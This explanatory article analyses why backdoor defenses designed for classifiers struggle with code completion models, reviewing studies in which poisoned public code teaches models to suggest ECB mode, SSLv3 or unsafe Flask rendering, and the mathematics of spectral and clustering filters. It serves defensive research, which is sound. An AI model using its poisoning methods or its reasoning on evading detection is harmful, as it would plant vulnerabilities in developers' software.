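# Why backdoor defenses built around a target label fail for generative code completion

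## How a code completion model can be taught to suggest vulnerable code

A code completion model is a language model that runs inside a developer's editor and suggests how to continue the code they have typed. Almost all such models learn from large collections of public source code, much of it from GitHub, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore plant files in the public code that teach the model to suggest vulnerable code in situations the attacker chooses. Security researchers have several standard methods of searching training data for planted samples. They developed the best known of these for classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. These methods look inside one class for samples that don't belong there, but a code completion model doesn't sort its inputs into classes.

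### From typed code to a suggestion

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process to produce a longer completion.

A code completion model is trained on real files. For a file with tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the model's weights to reduce −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer at every position is the next token in the file. After `import numpy as`, a trained model gives `np` a probability of almost 100%, because nearly every Python programmer writes that.

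A model processes its input through layers of artificial neurons to produce a prediction, and the outputs of these neurons are called activations. The vector of activations for an input is the model's representation of that input. For a completion model, researchers often use the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the prediction. Inputs that the model treats alike tend to have representations that are close together, so people searching for planted files examine the representations as well as the files.

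### Choosing an encryption mode

To encrypt a message in Python with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, a developer might type `AES.new(key, AES.` and must then name a mode of operation. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested a completion model at this point in the source code of basicRAT, a small research program that encrypts its network traffic. Before any tampering, the model gave 91.7% to CBC mode, 3.8% to ECB and 2.6% to CTR. The program's author had used CBC, and ECB would have been a serious mistake.

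AES encrypts exactly 128 bits, or sixteen bytes, at a time, so a longer message needs a rule, called the mode, for applying the cipher repeatedly. ECB (Electronic Codebook) mode is insecure because it encrypts each block separately: Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ), where K is the key, Pᵢ is a block of the message and Cᵢ is the encrypted block. Equal message blocks therefore give equal encrypted blocks. If two customer records hold the same sixteen-byte field at a block boundary, anyone who sees the encrypted file can tell that the fields match, even without the key. CBC (Cipher Block Chaining) mode hides these repeats by combining each message block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it, Cᵢ = E(K, Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), starting from an unpredictable value.

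The best-known picture of the leak dates from 2004, when a Wikipedia contributor encrypted a bitmap of the Linux penguin in ECB mode and the bird's outline remained clearly visible. The blog post *The ECB Penguin* describes the image's history. A lecture in Columbia University's *Introduction to Cryptography* states, "Except for special purposes, never use ECB mode."

But code that uses ECB runs without errors, decrypts messages correctly and passes ordinary functional tests. ECB is also tempting to use. *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023), a survey for the US standards agency NIST, notes that it is the easiest mode to implement because it needs no starting value. The survey also names well-known software that became vulnerable by using ECB, including the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, the Jenkins build server and Zoom. Mistakes with cryptography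 are common in general. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, by Egele, Brumley and colleagues, examined 11,748 apps that used cryptographic functions and found at least one mistake, not necessarily involving ECB, in 10,327 of them (88%).

Some uses of ECB are legitimate. Mouha and Dworkin describe one in the US government's identity cards, where a reader checks that a card is genuine by sending it a single block to encrypt. No pattern can leak, because there is only one block and it is not secret. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a draft of NIST's transition rules, would disallow ECB for encrypting secret data but still allow programs to decrypt old data with it. Programs that read old files will therefore contain the word ECB for years, and a defender who removed every training file that mentions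 the mode would also remove unpoisoned code, some of it correct.

### The 2021 demonstration

An attacker who wants the model to recommend ECB plants public code files, called poisoned samples, in which AES calls use ECB. Ordinary training on these files raises the probability that the model suggests ECB in that context. The context is the trigger, ECB is the insecure completion (Schuster and colleagues call it the bait), and the learned habit of suggesting ECB there is the backdoor. The attacker doesn't control the victim's editor, so the trigger has to be something developers type on their own. Code that selects an encryption mode works well because developers write it in ordinary work and a wrong choice does damage.

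Schuster and colleagues were the first to show that a code completion model can be taught to suggest vulnerable code. They trained two models on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One was GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI with a little over 100 million parameters. The other was their own version of Pythia, a smaller Microsoft model that reads code as a syntax tree and predicts only attributes, such as the method or constant that follows a dot. This Pythia is unrelated to the later family of language models with the same name.

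ECB was one of three insecure choices. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections. An attacker positioned between the two parties can exploit it to steal passwords. SSLv3 is a plausible suggestion because Python's usual safe option at the time had a similar name, SSLv23. The third was a low iteration count in password-based encryption, where a program turns a password into a key by hashing it repeatedly. The recommended minimum was 1,000 rounds, and fewer rounds reduce the computation needed to guess the password. Pythia could not learn this last choice because it suggests only attributes, and an iteration count is a number.

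The attacks differed in how much access the attacker had. In model poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes the model directly on the crafted files. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add files to the public code, and someone else does the training. Data poisoning is the weaker attack, and it is the one that matters for defenses that screen training data. To measure untargeted data poisoning, which is meant to affect every developer, Schuster and colleagues took 1,500 files from repositories that the models had not trained on and inserted a line that called for the security choice. They then recorded how often the models suggested the insecure option first and how much probability (the model's "confidence") they gave it.

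| Model and insecure choice | Top suggestion, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% → 100.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 21.4% → 60.9% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 0.6% → 77.4% | 8.0% → 24.5% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 36.9% |

The middle column is close to what later papers call the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts or completions in which the attacker's output appears. The best-known result is in the first row, where GPT-2 went from never suggesting ECB first to always suggesting it first. A separate program analyzer had already narrowed the candidates to attributes of the AES module, so ECB competed only with CBC and the module's other attributes, not the whole vocabulary. This is a fair test because real editors combine models and analyzers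 in much the same way. The attack was weaker on Pythia, where it never made ECB the first suggestion but raised the share of files with ECB in the top five from 72.8% to 91.8%.

Poisoning barely changed overall accuracy, so a team that watched only that score would not have noticed it. The clean GPT-2 model's top five suggestions included the developer's real choice 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% to 92.9% for the poisoned versions. Accuracy did fall closer to the trigger. Averaged over the test files, it dropped from 60% to 50% on other attributes of the AES module, and from 41% to 29% on other attributes of the SSL module.

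The targeted attacks were meant to confine the insecure completion to one victim, so the trigger also included text typical of that victim's files, such as a company's copyright line. Data poisoning only partly achieved this. GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 49.5% of the targeted files, but also in 22.0% of unrelated files. The attack on Pythia was better contained, with SSLv3 ranked first in 96.7% of targeted files and 11.7% of unrelated ones.

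Schuster and colleagues trained their GPT-2 in about twelve hours on a single graphics card. Today's completion tools run on vastly larger models, and concern about manipulated suggestions has grown. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) call learning-based completion central to modern code editors and warn that a single manipulated system can put vulnerabilities into many programs. Schuster and colleagues also tested existing defenses in their 2021 paper and judged them largely ineffective, and much of the later argument starts from that finding.

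### How a classifier backdoor differs

Most of those defenses were developed for a different kind of attack. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector on 8,612 images to classify US traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They added copies of training images with a small sticker on the sign, and relabeled the stop signs in those copies as speed-limit signs. The sticker is the trigger, and speed limit is the target label, the one class to which the attacker sends every triggered input. Each altered stop sign has a flipped label, which contradicts the image.

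Gu and colleagues' attack worked with all three stickers they tried (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower). The backdoored detectors classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the untampered detector's 90.0%. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was in the picture, which shows that a backdoor in a classifier can leave a visible mark on the representations.

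The poisoned images are all filed under "speed limit" with genuine speed-limit signs, so a person who opened that folder would find stop signs among them.

The file that teaches a model to suggest ECB has no class label, correct or flipped. Instead, each token in the file serves in turn as the answer the model should have predicted, drawn from a vocabulary that had 47,000 entries in the Pythia version. Almost all of those tokens are ordinary code, and even the harmful one is consistent with the code around it, since honest programmers write the same line. A defender could gather every file that uses ECB and treat them as a class, but only after guessing that the attacker chose ECB. The attacker could also have chosen SSLv3, or some function nobody had thought to worry about.

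### Measuring a defense

A defense that screens training data flags some files as suspicious, and three numbers describe how well it does. For example, an attacker might plant 20 files that promote ECB in a set of 1,000 files that choose an encryption mode. The poisoning rate, ε, is the share of poisoned samples in the set being examined, here 2%. The defense might flag 114 files, 16 poisoned and 98 clean.

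Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the defense flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 16 of 114, or about 14%. About six in seven flagged samples are therefore clean, and four poisoned samples still go into training, even though the recall and false positive rate seem respectable.

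Precision also depends heavily on ε. If the same 20 poisoned files were in a set of 10,000, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged, the defense would flag 16 of them along with 998 clean files, and precision would drop below 2%. Public code collections are large and an attacker's share of them is likely to be small, so high recall alone is little evidence that a defense is usable.

A defender can check the traffic sign data for outliers one class at a time, but the ECB example has no classes to check. Do poisoned files still differ from clean ones in a way that a defender can detect without classes, and with an acceptable false positive rate?

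## What the defenses do with the label

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, are the two best-known defenses that screen training data. Both assume that a model with a backdoor represents poisoned and clean samples differently, so a defender can train a model on the suspect data and look for two groups among its representations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability. It argues that every defense needs some assumption about the data or the attack, because detecting poisoned samples is ill-defined without one. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both search one class at a time, and they rely on the class label again at several later points.

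### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
2. Take the samples under one label, x₁ to xₙ, and compute the representation R(xᵢ) of each.
3. Center the representations by subtracting their mean, R̄, and stack them as the rows of a matrix M.
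4. Find the top right singular vector of M. This is a vector v of length 1 that points in the direction in which the centered representations vary most.
5. Give each sample the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Remove the 1.5εn samples with the highest scores, where ε is the highest poisoning rate the defender expects under the label.
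7. After doing this for every label, retrain the classifier from scratch on the remaining samples.

Poisoned samples should score highly because training strengthens the network's response to the trigger, a mark that appears only on images under one label and so predicts that label almost perfectly. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels, where ordinary differences between photographs obscure the mark.

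They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. The attacker put a small colored mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) on images from one class, such as airplanes, labeled them as another class, such as birds, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. In the sixteen main experiments, the poisoned network classified between 74.2% and 99.9% of marked test images as the target class. After one round of filtering and retraining, that share was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained without poisoned data. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen experiments. It did worst on the weakest attack, where it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, a recall of 77%.

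The filter also removes many clean images. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) point out in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that it has no step that decides whether the data is poisoned at all, so it removes the same number of images from every class. If the defender expects 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750. At least 3,500 of these are clean, so precision is below 7% even with perfect recall. CIFAR-10 has enough images to lose this many, and accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%.

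Tran and colleagues also tested whether the method needs the clean samples in a class to be alike. They merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and added marked automobiles to it. The filter found every marked automobile in all eight runs. The clean samples under a label can therefore vary a good deal, as long as the poisoned samples differ from them even more.

### How far apart the groups must be

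A lemma in the same paper makes that last condition precise. Call the distribution of clean representations under one label D and the distribution of poisoned ones W, with means μ_D and μ_W. A share ε of the samples, less than half, comes from W. The number σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The lemma states that the filter can separate the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

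The left side is the squared distance between the two means. "Separate" means that some cutoff along v has less than a fraction ε of the clean samples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples short of it.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the right side is 120σ², so the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. The lemma then guarantees a recall above 95% and a false positive rate below 5%. Precision could still be barely above 50%, because 5% of the clean samples and 95% of the poisoned ones are the same number of samples.

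The proof depends on the variance the poisoned group adds. Mixing two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² to the variance along the line between their means. With 5% of the samples 11 standard deviations away, this is about 5.7σ², while neither group alone has variance above σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest variation must therefore lie close to the line between the means. Along that line, a sample at the clean mean has an outlier score of about 0.3σ², and a sample at the poisoned mean has one of about 109σ². Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then limits the number of samples on the wrong side of the cutoff.

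Since ε is in the denominator, the required distance grows as the poison gets rarer. At a rate of 0.5%, it rises from 11 to about 35 standard deviations. A version of the lemma for finite training sets replaces the 6 with a 10 and requires enough samples.

The lemma guarantees that the filter works on data that meets its condition, but the filter can also work on data that doesn't. For example, adding marked airplanes to the bird class shifted the mean representation by 6.2 and raised the largest singular value of M from 1,194 to 1,613. If there were 500 marked airplanes, the two means would be about 68 units apart, and the lemma would require at least 137. Yet the filter removed nearly all the poisoned images in experiments of this kind.

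### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A backdoored network labels both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons, and that difference should be visible in the activations.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample and groups them by label. The published pseudocode groups them by predicted class instead, which nearly always matches the label once the network has learned its training data. Distances are less informative in high-dimensional spaces, so the defender uses independent component analysis to reduce each group to ten dimensions. The 2-means algorithm then splits each group in two. It places two centers, assigns each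 sample to the nearer one, moves each center to the mean of its samples and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three kinds of data:

- **Handwritten digits.** On the MNIST data set, they added a small pattern to images of each digit and labeled them as the next digit up. With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the samples correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels managed only 58.6%.
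- **Traffic signs.** They repeated Gu and colleagues' stop-sign attack on the LISA data set, with an image of a Post-it note as the trigger. Clustering sorted every sample correctly at poisoning rates of 15% and 33%. At 10% or less, the backdoor did not take hold, so there was nothing to test.
- **Movie reviews.** They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes and labeled them negative. Clustering again made no mistakes, with 10% of the negative class poisoned.

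These are high poisoning rates. Guo and colleagues also cite later work in which 2-means could not separate the groups on CIFAR-10 when the trigger was a single pixel.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, and at worst 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can distrust any cluster smaller than that share.

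The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. It is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all samples, where a is a sample's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. A high score suggests two real groups. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

Exclusionary reclassification takes more computation. The defender removes the suspect cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. Let l be the number of removed samples that the new network assigns to their original label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below a threshold, normally 1, the defender treats the cluster as poisoned.

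Suppose 1,000 images carry the label "speed limit" and clustering splits them into 850 and 150. A network trained without the 150 classifies 138 of them as stop signs, 3 as speed limits and 9 as other signs. The ratio of speed limits to stop signs, l/p, is 3/138, or about 0.02, so the cluster is almost certainly poisoned. If the 150 had been genuine speed-limit signs of an unusual design, the network might have classified 120 as speed limits and 15 as warning signs, for a score of 8. In the poisoned case, the defender also learns that the images were originally stop signs, and can correct their labels instead of deleting them. When Chen and colleagues did this with the digits, the network recovered after 14 passes over the corrected images, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

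The tests did not perform equally well, as these results from Chen and colleagues show:

| Class | Version | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | l/p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | Poisoned | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Digit 4 | Clean | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | Poisoned | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Speed-limit signs | Clean | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | Poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
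| Warning signs | Clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | Poisoned | 9% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative reviews | Clean | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

Poison was hard to detect in the warning signs because their silhouette score was the same with and without it, and the poisoned cluster was about as large as the smaller cluster in a clean class of digits. Only exclusionary reclassification clearly separated poisoned clusters from clean ones. Across all ten classes tested, its scores were at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best automatic test.

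### Other ways to check a label

Exclusionary reclassification is a label-consistency check that compares a sample's label with the prediction of a model trained without that sample. A version that takes less compute needs some trusted data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to examine 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned and mislabeled. They ranked the images by loss, which is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the image's label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random sample of 300.

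A defense can also check a sample's label against the labels of its neighbors. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, find the k training samples closest to each sample and change its label if enough of them agree on a different one. On three two-class tasks, flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by between 2.8 and 6, and relabeling brought it almost back to its clean level. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, measure closeness between representations and delete any sample whose label is not the most common among its neighbors. On CIFAR-10 they removed 799 of 800 poisoned images in one attack and all 510 in another, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images. The poisoned images looked correctly labeled to a person, but the attacker had altered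 them so that the network represented a frog, for example, like an airplane, and its neighbors were therefore airplanes. These attacks aimed to make the network misclassify one particular image and used no trigger, so the results don't show that the check would catch a backdoor.

*Neural Cleanse* examines a trained model instead of its training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut into the target class, so a small change to an image is enough to move it there. For each label, they search for the smallest patch that makes the model assign nearly all clean images to that label. The search minimizes the classification loss plus λ|m|, where the mask m marks which pixels the patch covers, |m| is its size, and λ is the weight given to size. They then flag any label whose patch is smaller than the median by more than twice the typical deviation. This identified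 the target label in all six backdoored models they tested and flagged nothing in the clean versions. In one backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it also wrongly flagged 23 clean labels. The full search of that model took 5.2 hours, because search time grows with the number of labels. The comparison also assumes that most labels are clean.

### Four jobs of the label

Together, these defenses use the label in four ways: to divide the data, to raise the proportion of poisoned examples in the group being searched, to detect contradictions between content and label, and to identify which cluster to distrust.

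Dividing the data by label gives the defender a group of clean samples that have something in common. Across all of CIFAR-10, the largest differences between representations are likely to be between ordinary classes, such as birds and trucks, and the top singular vector would probably capture one of those. Within the bird class alone, the largest difference can be between the real birds and a few hundred marked airplanes labeled as birds. Guo and colleagues note that defenses of this kind assume at least one class contains both clean and poisoned samples, while the others are clean.

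Dividing the training set by label also raises ε, the share of samples that are poisoned. Guo and colleagues distinguish the share in the whole training set from the share within a class. In Tran and colleagues' smaller attack, 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the training set but 4.8% of the images labeled "bird". By the separation lemma, this increase reduces the required distance between the means from about 35 standard deviations to about 11, without counting the lower variance within a single class.

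A higher poisoning rate can also hurt the defender. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), an attack that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 put all the poisoned images into one class, making up half of that class. Activation clustering flags only a small minority of a class, and it flagged nothing in any of five runs. On a chest X-ray dataset with 28% of the target class poisoned, it found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. Spectral signatures also dropped to near chance on the half-poisoned class. The paper does not explain this drop, but the lemma's guarantee does not apply there because it requires ε to be below one half.

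A person who finds a stop sign in the speed-limit folder, or a review that begins "Best indie of the year" among the negative ones, notices that the content contradicts the label. Label-consistency checks test for this contradiction directly. Chen and colleagues suspect that it also helps clustering. A network trained to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs has learned to represent them differently, so a mislabeled stop sign stays close to the other stop signs. Its training did not require it to separate one kind of speed-limit sign from another.

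Finally, the defender uses the label after the search to choose between two clusters. Exclusionary reclassification treats a cluster as suspect if the new network assigns its samples to another class. Comparing the clusters' relative sizes depends less on the label, but it still requires an assumption about how much of one class an attacker could have poisoned. Neural Cleanse uses the other labels to estimate how large a patch normally has to be.

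### Clean-label attacks

Defenses for classifiers had already lost one of these four aids before anyone applied them to code completion. Turner and colleagues tested whether a backdoor needs flipped labels. Adding a trigger to correctly labeled images barely worked, because the network could classify the images without learning the trigger. The researchers therefore also altered the images slightly, so that a person could still recognize the object but it was harder for the network to classify without relying on the trigger. Attacks that keep the labels correct are called clean-label attacks. For five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, altering 75 images (1.5% of the target class) was enough to make the network assign more than half of triggered test images to that class.

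A person who opens the "bird" folder after such an attack sees only birds. The network's training loss doesn't reveal the poisoned images either, since their loss was similar to that of clean images and often much lower. It stayed high only when Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that poisoned samples with flipped labels are often the easiest for spectral signatures and activation clustering to detect. Much of the early success of these defenses therefore came against the easier kind of attack.

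Later attacks weakened other parts of the defense. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs poisoned images equal to only 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. Even a search confined to the right class would face a poisoning rate of 0.5%, at which the lemma requires a distance of about 35 standard deviations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that poisoned and clean samples separate under a wide range of existing attacks. They then designed attacks that suppress this separation and found that defenses relying on it performed poorly.

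All of these attacks still have a target label, so the poisoned images end up together in one class. The defender can search for them in that class, where they make up a larger share of the images than in the whole training set.

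## The view that the failure is built in

A code completion model has no target label, and some researchers conclude that defenses made for classifiers cannot carry over to it. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) came close to this view in *TROJANPUZZLE*, which introduced new poisoning attacks on completion models. They wrote that methods for detecting a backdoored model are mainly tailored to classification and "cannot directly apply to generation tasks". *BadJudge* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, claims more broadly that no method which loops over the possible outputs can apply to generation.

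Aghakhani and colleagues were writing about methods like Neural Cleanse, which inspect a finished model. Extending their remark to methods that screen training data requires a further argument, because those methods use the label to divide the data, raise the poison's share of the group they search, expose contradictions and decide which cluster to distrust. Without labels, the two obvious substitutes are to treat the whole corpus as one class or each possible next token as a class. The case for built-in failure is that neither substitute serves all four purposes.

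Some of the pessimism may only reflect a lack of testing. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) found that researchers had validated many defenses only on simple text classification and had not yet explored text generation. The argument that the failure is built in therefore has to rest on how the methods work.

### One class for the whole corpus

The spectral signature method runs on any set of vectors, so a defender can skip sorting by label and compute one top direction for the entire corpus. The first problem is that ε, the poisoned fraction, becomes much smaller. Tran and colleagues' larger attack added 500 poisoned images to 5,000 clean images of one label, so ε was 9.1%. By the separation lemma, the two means must then be √(6/0.091), or about 8, standard deviations apart. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a completion model on 80,000 Python files,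 160 of them poisoned. With no label to narrow the search, ε is 0.2%, and the required distance rises to √(6/0.002), or about 55 standard deviations. When they doubled the set to 160,000 files with the same 160 poisoned, the attack worked about as well, but the required distance would rise to about 77 standard deviations.

The standard deviation is probably also larger, because a whole corpus of code should vary more than a group of files that have something in common.

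But the lemma's condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a corpus that doesn't meet it, like the marked airplanes among the birds, loses only the guarantee. To argue that the filter fails on code, one has to work out which direction it would pick.

Write Δ for the difference between the clean and poisoned means. In the pooled data, the clean mean is εΔ from the overall mean, and the poisoned mean is (1 − ε)Δ away on the other side. Weighting the squares of these distances by the sizes of the groups gives (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε). The covariance matrix of the pooled data is therefore

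Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned groups. The variance of the data along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀΣu, and the last term contributes ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)² to it. Only this term depends on the gap between the groups, and it has to compete with all the ordinary variety in Σ_D. The factor ε(1 − ε) is 0.083 in the image example and 0.002 in the code example, about 41 times smaller.

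Suppose that both groups have variance 1 along Δ and that their means are 20 standard deviations apart. The gap adds 33 to the variance along Δ in the image example but only 0.8 in the code example, where the total is therefore 1.8. If the variance among honest files exceeds 1.8 in some direction at right angles to Δ, the filter will score files along that direction instead, and poisoned files will score much like any others. The filter would then remove 1.5 × 160 = 240 files and catch, on average, about 0.5 poisoned files, even though the two groups are almost perfectly separable along Δ.

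Groups of clean files add variance by the same formula. A group that makes up a share p of the corpus, with a mean at distance d from the mean of the rest, adds p(1 − p)d². If a corpus were half Python and half Java, the difference between the languages would add a quarter of the squared distance between them. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the poisoned files would have to be about 11 times as far from the clean files as Python is from Java to add as much variance. To match a group that made up only 5% of the corpus, such as test files, they would still have to be about five times as far away as that group is from the rest. The top direction depends on how common a group is as well as how unusual it is, so the rarity of poisoned files makes them less likely to determine it.

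Real representations vary mostly in ordinary ways. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, plotted the main directions of variation in the representations of CodeT5+, a code model, and found that snippets in Go, Python and C# formed separate clusters. They also used the model to search for code in another language that did the same job as a given snippet. Its average score was 89.5 out of 100 when the collection held only code in the other language, and 29.9 when it also held code in the snippet's own language, because the model tended to rank code in the same language above code with the same meaning. For ordinary text, *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that the top two directions in two language models, BERT and XLNet, strongly reflected how common a word is. These results make the covariance argument plausible but don't settle it, because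 none of these models is a modern completion model.

The top direction can miss the poison even inside a single class. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) hid between 64 and 256 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones with the same label. Tran and colleagues' filter failed throughout this range, although it worked with 512 or more. It removed clean images, and the trigger then worked on the retrained network more often than it would have without filtering. Hayase and colleagues traced the failure to the clean images, which varied more along other directions than along the one that separated them from the poison. They report that this is common in real data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs an example of the same effect, in which the top direction becomes almost unrelated to the poison as the variance of the clean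 data grows. The poisoned points then land near the center, and filtering can only raise their share of the data.

Two earlier experiments seem to count against this argument. Tran and colleagues' filter still worked after they merged cats and dogs into one class. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, and activation clustering still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly. In both cases, however, the researchers trained the network on the merged label, so by Chen and colleagues' explanation it never had to learn to tell the merged classes apart. A completion model does have to distinguish Python from Java, and a web server from a test file, because different tokens follow in each. This reply extends Chen and colleagues' explanation to a kind of model they did not test, but it is a reason to doubt that merged image classes resemble a pooled corpus.

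To remedy this, Hayase and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with methods that tolerate some poison, then rescale the data so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. This exposes a gap between clean and poisoned samples even in a direction where the data originally varied little. With this step, their defense removed the backdoor at every poisoning level they tried in the same experiment. It might help with code too, but the full defense first identifies the target label and then examines only the samples under that label. The estimate's guarantee also requires on the order of d²/ε² samples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoning rate. Moving from a poisoning rate of 5% to 0.2% multiplies that number by 625, whereas moving from 5,000 images to 80,000 files supplies only 16 times as many samples. Even with images, Hayase and colleagues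 had too little data and had to reduce the number of dimensions first, and keeping the wrong number could make the method fail completely.

Activation clustering on a pooled corpus would face a similar problem, since it might well split the files by language. The smaller cluster would then contain the files in the less common language.

### One class for each next token

The other substitute uses the next token as the class. A completion model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so each position in a file can count as a sample and the token that follows as its label. Wu and Papyan (2024) analyze language models this way in *Linguistic Collapse*. For every token in the vocabulary, they group the representations of all the contexts that precede it and compute their mean and variance. A defender could run spectral signatures or activation clustering on these groups.

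A defender would have many groups to search. Wu and Papyan put the vocabulary of GPT-2 at about 50,000 tokens and that of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, at about 128,000. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of clean classes, a defender with 50,000 classes would have 500 false alarms to investigate. But *BadJudge* overstates the case, because the number of classes alone doesn't make a search impossible. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes two scanners that try each token in a vocabulary, one at a time, as the possible start of a hidden output. However, these scanners examine what the model writes next, not a class of training samples.

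A larger difficulty is that the classes differ enormously in size, whereas those in CIFAR-10 are all the same size. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/k, where k is its rank, so the hundredth most common token appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. In one data set used in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025), about 40% of the tokens occurred fewer than ten times.

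For example, Aghakhani and colleagues tested an attack involving Flask, a Python framework for websites. The safe way to fill in a page template in Flask is to call `render_template()`. The attacker wants the model to write code that opens the template file and passes its contents to `jinja2.Template().render()` instead. This bypasses Flask's protection against cross-site scripting, an attack in which text from one user runs as code in another user's browser. The insecure completion starts with the token `with`, which is common in Python, and later includes much rarer tokens. The next table uses invented counts for a corpus with 160 poisoned files, and assumes that each word is a single token and appears once in each poisoned file.

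| Next token | Honest uses | Poisoned uses | Poisoned share | Distance the lemma requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `with` | 40,000 | 160 | 0.4% | 39σ |
| `jinja2` | 640 | 160 | 20% | 5.5σ |
| `Template` | 40 | 160 | 80% | No guarantee |

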